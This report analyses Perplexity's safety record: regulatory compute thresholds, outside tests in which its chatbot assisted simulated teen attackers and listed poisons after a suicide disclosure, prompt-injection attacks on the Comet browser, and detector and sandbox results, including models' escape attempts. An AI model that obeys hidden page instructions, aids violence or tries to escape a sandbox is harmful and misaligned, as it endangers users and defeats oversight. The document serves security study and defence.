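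The models that Perplexity is known to have retrained are far below the computing threshold. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, or a sixteenth of the threshold. DeepSeek-R1's base model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24. Perplexity's retraining would have added very little, so its revenue doesn't matter here.

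That could change if Perplexity retrained a much larger open-weight model. SB 53 counts the operations in a model's original training together with those in later modifications. A company that retrained a model already above 10^26 operations might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, and whether it needed a framework would then depend on its revenue.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible as its provider under EU rules when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For R1, a third would mean processing roughly five trillion tokens. To reach that with its 40,000 prompts, Perplexity would have had to process more than 120 million tokens per prompt. R1 1776 is far below the threshold, and Sonar would need a similarly large amount of retraining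 to reach it.

Even a company that became a provider would not automatically need a safety framework. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

### Whether Perplexity should have one anyway

Perplexity has a reasonable case for leaving frontier safety work to others. Frontier safety frameworks are mainly for companies that train the most capable models. The suppliers of Perplexity's closed models test them before Perplexity can sell access, so it would gain little by repeating every test.

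The frameworks also partly support Srinivas's argument that dangerous information is already public. Microsoft's plan, which METR quotes, treats a model as low risk for weapons of mass destruction if it refuses questions about them or gives only publicly available information. OpenAI compares a model's help with what someone could do using the tools of 2021, which included search engines.

But one of OpenAI's own results weakens that defence. METR reports that OpenAI found its deep research models, before it added safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Deep research searches the web and writes a long cited report, so it is much closer to Perplexity's product than an ordinary chatbot is. A system that works from public pages can evidently come close to a severe-risk threshold. Suppliers may not have tested their models with Perplexity's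 search index and instructions, and Perplexity is best placed to do that.

The suppliers' plans also vary in quality. For safety frameworks alone, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. DeepSeek, which had published no framework, got an F. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

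Perplexity's case for relying on its suppliers' safety frameworks is weakest for R1 1776, because DeepSeek had no framework for it to rely on when it released the model. A useful framework for retraining models could be short. Perplexity could compare harmful answers before and after retraining, set a limit on how much worse the model may get, and test the version that customers will use. Testing that version might have caught the censorship that returned when Perplexity compressed its 70B model.

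A plan on this scale has precedents. Cohere's framework covers more ordinary harms, including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR has drafted an example for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. Testing open weights before release is especially important because Perplexity can't recall them afterwards.

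## How the deployed products behaved in outside tests

Two outside organisations tested Perplexity's answer engine in 2025 and 2026, and several security teams tested Comet, the company's web browser.

### Questions from teenagers who seemed to be planning violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online harms and campaigns for regulation, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They published the results on March 11, 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that the scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

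In each conversation, according to AI Productivity, the tester first sent messages that suggested a troubled state of mind, then asked about past attacks, and finally about specific targets and weapons. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the prompts also contained clues to a motive, such as racist remarks or incel terminology.

Perplexity assisted the supposed attacker in 100% of its responses, and Meta AI did so in 97%. The average for all ten chatbots was about 75%. Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of 12%.

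If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, Perplexity failed 72 times out of 72 and Meta AI failed 70 times. That difference is too small to show that Perplexity is less safe than Meta AI. The tests also covered only 18 scenarios, and answers to related prompts tend to be similar, so the 72 responses provide less evidence than 72 unrelated tests would. Gizmodo considered the study limited in its scope and statistical rigour. That criticism is fair, but a chatbot that reliably refused such requests would not have failed every time.

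The percentage does not measure how dangerous the answers were. In slides on CCDH's research, Kaun (2026) gives three examples of the "actionable information" that chatbots provided: where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons are best for mass harm, and maps or layouts of schools and political offices. An ordinary search engine will find a shop or a school map, but to recommend a weapon for mass harm, a chatbot has to compare the options for the attacker's purpose. Because the score counts both kinds of answer as assistance, it doesn't show how often Perplexity gave that kind of recommendation. CCDH and CNN could have measured how much the chatbots added by putting the same questions to an ordinary search engine and having someone compare the results without knowing which system produced them.

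Even so, the test weakens Srinivas's defence of direct answers. He argued that a person asking a sensitive question may have a good reason, and that's true of a question about rifles asked on its own. But in this test, the tester had given the chatbot reasons to suspect otherwise before asking about rifles. Missing those signs is much more excusable in a search engine that treats each query separately than in a product that holds a conversation.

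The results also show that a product built on another company's model can be more cautious than the supplier's own. Snapchat's My AI, which Gizmodo calls a ChatGPT wrapper, refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT helped more than half the time. Snapchat may have used a different version of the model or added its own instructions or filters.

### Crisis questions on a 15-year-old's account

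Common Sense Media focused on harm to users. Its testers ran 1,222 interactions between May 11 and August 11, 2026, mostly on paid accounts registered to a 15-year-old, and 533 of them were about mental health. Trained staff or scientific advisers scored the crisis responses, and a panel that included practising psychiatrists reviewed them.

The nonprofit Common Sense Media rated Perplexity an Unacceptable Risk, the lowest rating it gives. It weighs each harm by severity and likelihood instead of averaging scores, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a life-threatening failure. Perplexity failed on four of the five severe harms tested: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, impaired reality, and sexual exploitation and synthetic media. Google's AI search features received the same overall rating in July. Perplexity's 2024 rating was one step better, but Common Sense Media attributes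 the change mainly to its broader testing.

On 114 prompts that called for a crisis response, Perplexity's default chat referred the user to help 94% of the time, though often it only advised seeing a medical professional. For suicide and self-harm, default chat gave a crisis line 50% of the time, compared with 88% in Health mode, a setting that restricts sources to medical literature. For eating disorders, default chat gave one 23% of the time, and the only specialist helpline it offered had been disconnected since 2023. In conversations about psychosis, default chat validated delusional thinking in 22% of cases.

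The most worrying failure was in default chat. A tester disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked how to hide self-harm, and both default chat and Health mode urged emergency help. When the tester then asked which household chemicals were poisonous, default chat mentioned the earlier disclosure but still supplied a list, while Health mode declined and gave a crisis line.

By 2024 Srinivas seemed to favour direct answers about self-harm, but the product still responded protectively when the danger was explicit. A filter that checks one message at a time could produce this pattern by catching the first message and passing the second. But default chat had evidently processed the earlier disclosure, so the model also failed to act on it.

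### What the difference between modes shows

Health mode handled the same prompts much better, so Perplexity could have avoided the failure in default chat with the technology it had. The company may have given Health mode different instructions, added a filter or sent the questions to a different model. The medical sources may also have helped, since they are more likely than a page about household products to recommend a crisis line. Perplexity could make any of these changes to default chat without training a new model.

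Perplexity does not disclose which model it selects automatically, which makes it harder to tell whether a dangerous reply came from Sonar or from a supplier's model. Perplexity and the supplier would each need to fix a different thing. Later testers also can't tell whether an improvement came from better safeguards or from a change of model.

Perplexity runs standard searches for free accounts on Sonar. Those accounts received a referral 93% of the time, compared with 94% for paid accounts. The similarity is weak evidence that Perplexity's instructions or filters matter more than the model, but only if other models wrote many of the paid answers. A tester with a paid account could select one model and compare the modes, provided that Health mode uses that model.

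In the homework tests, Perplexity's tutoring feature, Learn Step-by-Step, turned on automatically for only 5 of 80 assignments. The feature is supposed to give hints instead of answers, and it withheld the answer in four of those five. Default chat completed 78% of its assignments, and Academic mode, which Perplexity markets to students, completed 83%.

The user's registered age made no difference that the testers could detect. Perplexity discussed pornography in detail with the 15-year-old's account and cited directories of pornographic sites. It blocked explicitly sexual roleplay but took part in romantic roleplay when the tester presented it as fiction.

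Perplexity also failed Common Sense Media's standard on a third of the 33 prompts about synthetic media. In one case, a tester asked about sextortion and intimate images made without consent, then asked for the best face-swapping tools, and Perplexity returned a ranked list. This failure is more debatable than the one about poisons, because adults use such tools for harmless videos and someone worried about sextortion might want to know what exists. Common Sense Media thinks Perplexity should never recommend these tools, but that would block many legitimate requests. Its case is stronger for accounts that Perplexity knows belong to minors.

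### Where Perplexity did well

Perplexity beat Google's two AI search features on several of Common Sense Media's measures:

| Measure | Perplexity default chat | Google AI Overview | Google AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a crisis line or medical referral | 94% | 58% | 77% |
| Rejected false premises | 100% | 50–56% | 73–80% |
| Bias and safety benchmarks, out of 5 | 4.64 | 3.95 | 4.04 |

The perfect score on false premises fits Perplexity's rule that the model should use only retrieved text, since a search should find no support for an event that never happened. The rule helps less when the retrieved pages are wrong or out of date. On questions about news from the previous few days, default chat gave fully accurate answers only 70% of the time.

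The benchmark comparison is less reliable because Common Sense Media used 100 prompts for Perplexity and 600 for Google, some of them from an 11-year-old's account. Perplexity also did much worse than Google on one benchmark, Winogender, which tests for gender bias, scoring 3.3 while Google's features scored 4.78 and 5.

Perplexity gave accurate and useful help every time a tester posed as a victim of synthetic media. It told them to preserve evidence, report the abuse and involve an adult, and named services that could get the images removed. But in other conversations, it helped with the tools that create such images.

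All the tests took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Perplexity adjusts some answers to the user's location, so crisis referrals may differ elsewhere. Common Sense Media sent Perplexity a draft for factual review, but the company did not respond.

### Hostile web pages in the Comet browser

Comet's AI assistant can read web pages and act on sites where the user has logged in, including email and banking. An attacker can exploit this access through prompt injection, by hiding text in a page or message that the assistant mistakes for its user's instructions. Refusing harmful requests from users does little to prevent this, because the user may have asked only for a summary.

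Perplexity knew of the risk before it launched Comet in 2025. It had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the product, and *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the firm's work. In April 2025 the auditors showed that hostile pages could make the assistant send a user's private Gmail messages to an attacker. The pages contained text disguised as something the assistant should obey, such as a security check or a message from the user. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

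Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, nevertheless found a related weakness that July. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe how a hidden comment on a public forum could lead Comet to give away a login code and with it the user's Perplexity account. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

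Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report and issued a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later version seemed to work, and Brave published its findings on August 20. Further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was building a similar assistant and had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the repeated failures are believable because an attacker can write a new hostile text when one is blocked.

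### BrowseSafe and its F1 score

In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a detector for hostile pages, along with a benchmark of 14,719 examples. As Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) explain in *BrowseSafe*, the software marks every tool that can bring in outside content, such as a web page or email, as untrusted. It takes the raw text from these tools, splits long pages into pieces and sends each piece to a small model that Perplexity retrained to recognise attacks. If the model flags any piece, the system withholds the whole page and gives the assistant a short notice instead, without the hostile text, so that the assistant cannot follow it while explaining the danger.

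Perplexity announced an F1 score of 0.91, while the paper gives 0.904. F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe had a recall of 0.841 and a precision of 0.978, which gives an F1 score of about 0.90. At those rates, if it checked 100 hostile pages and 100 harmless ones, it would catch about 84 attacks, miss about 16 and flag about two harmless pages by mistake.

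The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) described the F1 score as a 91% detection rate and concluded that nearly 10% of attacks got through. Based on the paper's recall, the share was about 16%. The F1 score was higher than the recall because precision was high.

That precision would fall if attacks were rarer, because the detector would have more harmless pages to misjudge for every real attack. If only one page in a thousand were hostile, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught. Perplexity's own data also suggest that most alarms can be false. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presented a larger benchmark in October 2026, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers removed duplicates, added other suspicious pages and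 had three AI models check them all. Only 58,036 passed as real attacks, so by that standard at most about a tenth of the classifier's alarms were correct. The paper does not name the classifier, and its operators may have accepted many false alarms to avoid missing attacks.

BrowseSafe also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Its F1 score fell to 0.788 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on attacks hidden in places they had left out of its training examples. The security firm Lasso got past the detector 36% of the time within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detectors make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate them, and that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

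The October benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them built around attacks from real websites. Each pair contains a hostile page and the same page without the attack, so a detector can't score well by learning only which topics or layouts attackers prefer. Perplexity's new text detector achieved F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the page format, and wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages. The detector was trained on the same collection, but Chen and colleagues tested it on separate pages.

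They also found that being able to recognise an attack doesn't stop a model from obeying it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hostile instruction, the model had identified the attack when asked about the page separately. This is a good reason to have a separate detector block the page before the assistant reads it.

Attackers who keep revising their attacks are a bigger problem. The original attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of seven models. Chen and colleagues then had a program revise each attack up to 64 times based on the model's responses. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Chen and colleagues tested the models without Perplexity's detector, so the figures do not measure Comet's own defences, but they show how much a test with fixed attacks can understate the risk.

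### Limiting the damage

A sandbox runs an agent in an isolated environment, so a hijacked or misbehaving agent can't easily reach the rest of the system. Dotson (2026) reported in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* that Perplexity launched one in July 2026. According to Albergotti (2026) in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*, the company released it as open source in October.

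The software, called SPACE, runs agents in small virtual machines. Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026) reports that leading models made 118 attempts to escape and that none succeeded. That is encouraging, but a method that worked 2% of the time would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of failing all 118 times. A sandbox also offers little protection for information the agent needs for its work. If a user lets an agent read and send email, a hostile message may cause the agent to misuse that access without escaping the sandbox.

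### Openness about security and silence about answers

Perplexity has been much more open about hostile web pages than about what its answer engine will refuse. It has published its detector's error rates and released the benchmark data so others can check them. In December 2026 it also described an AI-driven attack that sent its systems 48,000 requests in 13 minutes (Abdullahi, 2026, *Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes*). The company has published no comparable figures on how often its answer engine helps someone who seems to be planning violence, or fails to recognize that a user is suicidal.

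Part of the reason may be that security is less contentious, since nobody wants a web page to steal their email but people disagree about which questions an answer engine should refuse. Perplexity could still measure how its product behaves without settling that disagreement. It could adapt the paired pages in its October benchmark by asking the same question about household chemicals with and without an earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and publishing how often the answer changes in each mode.
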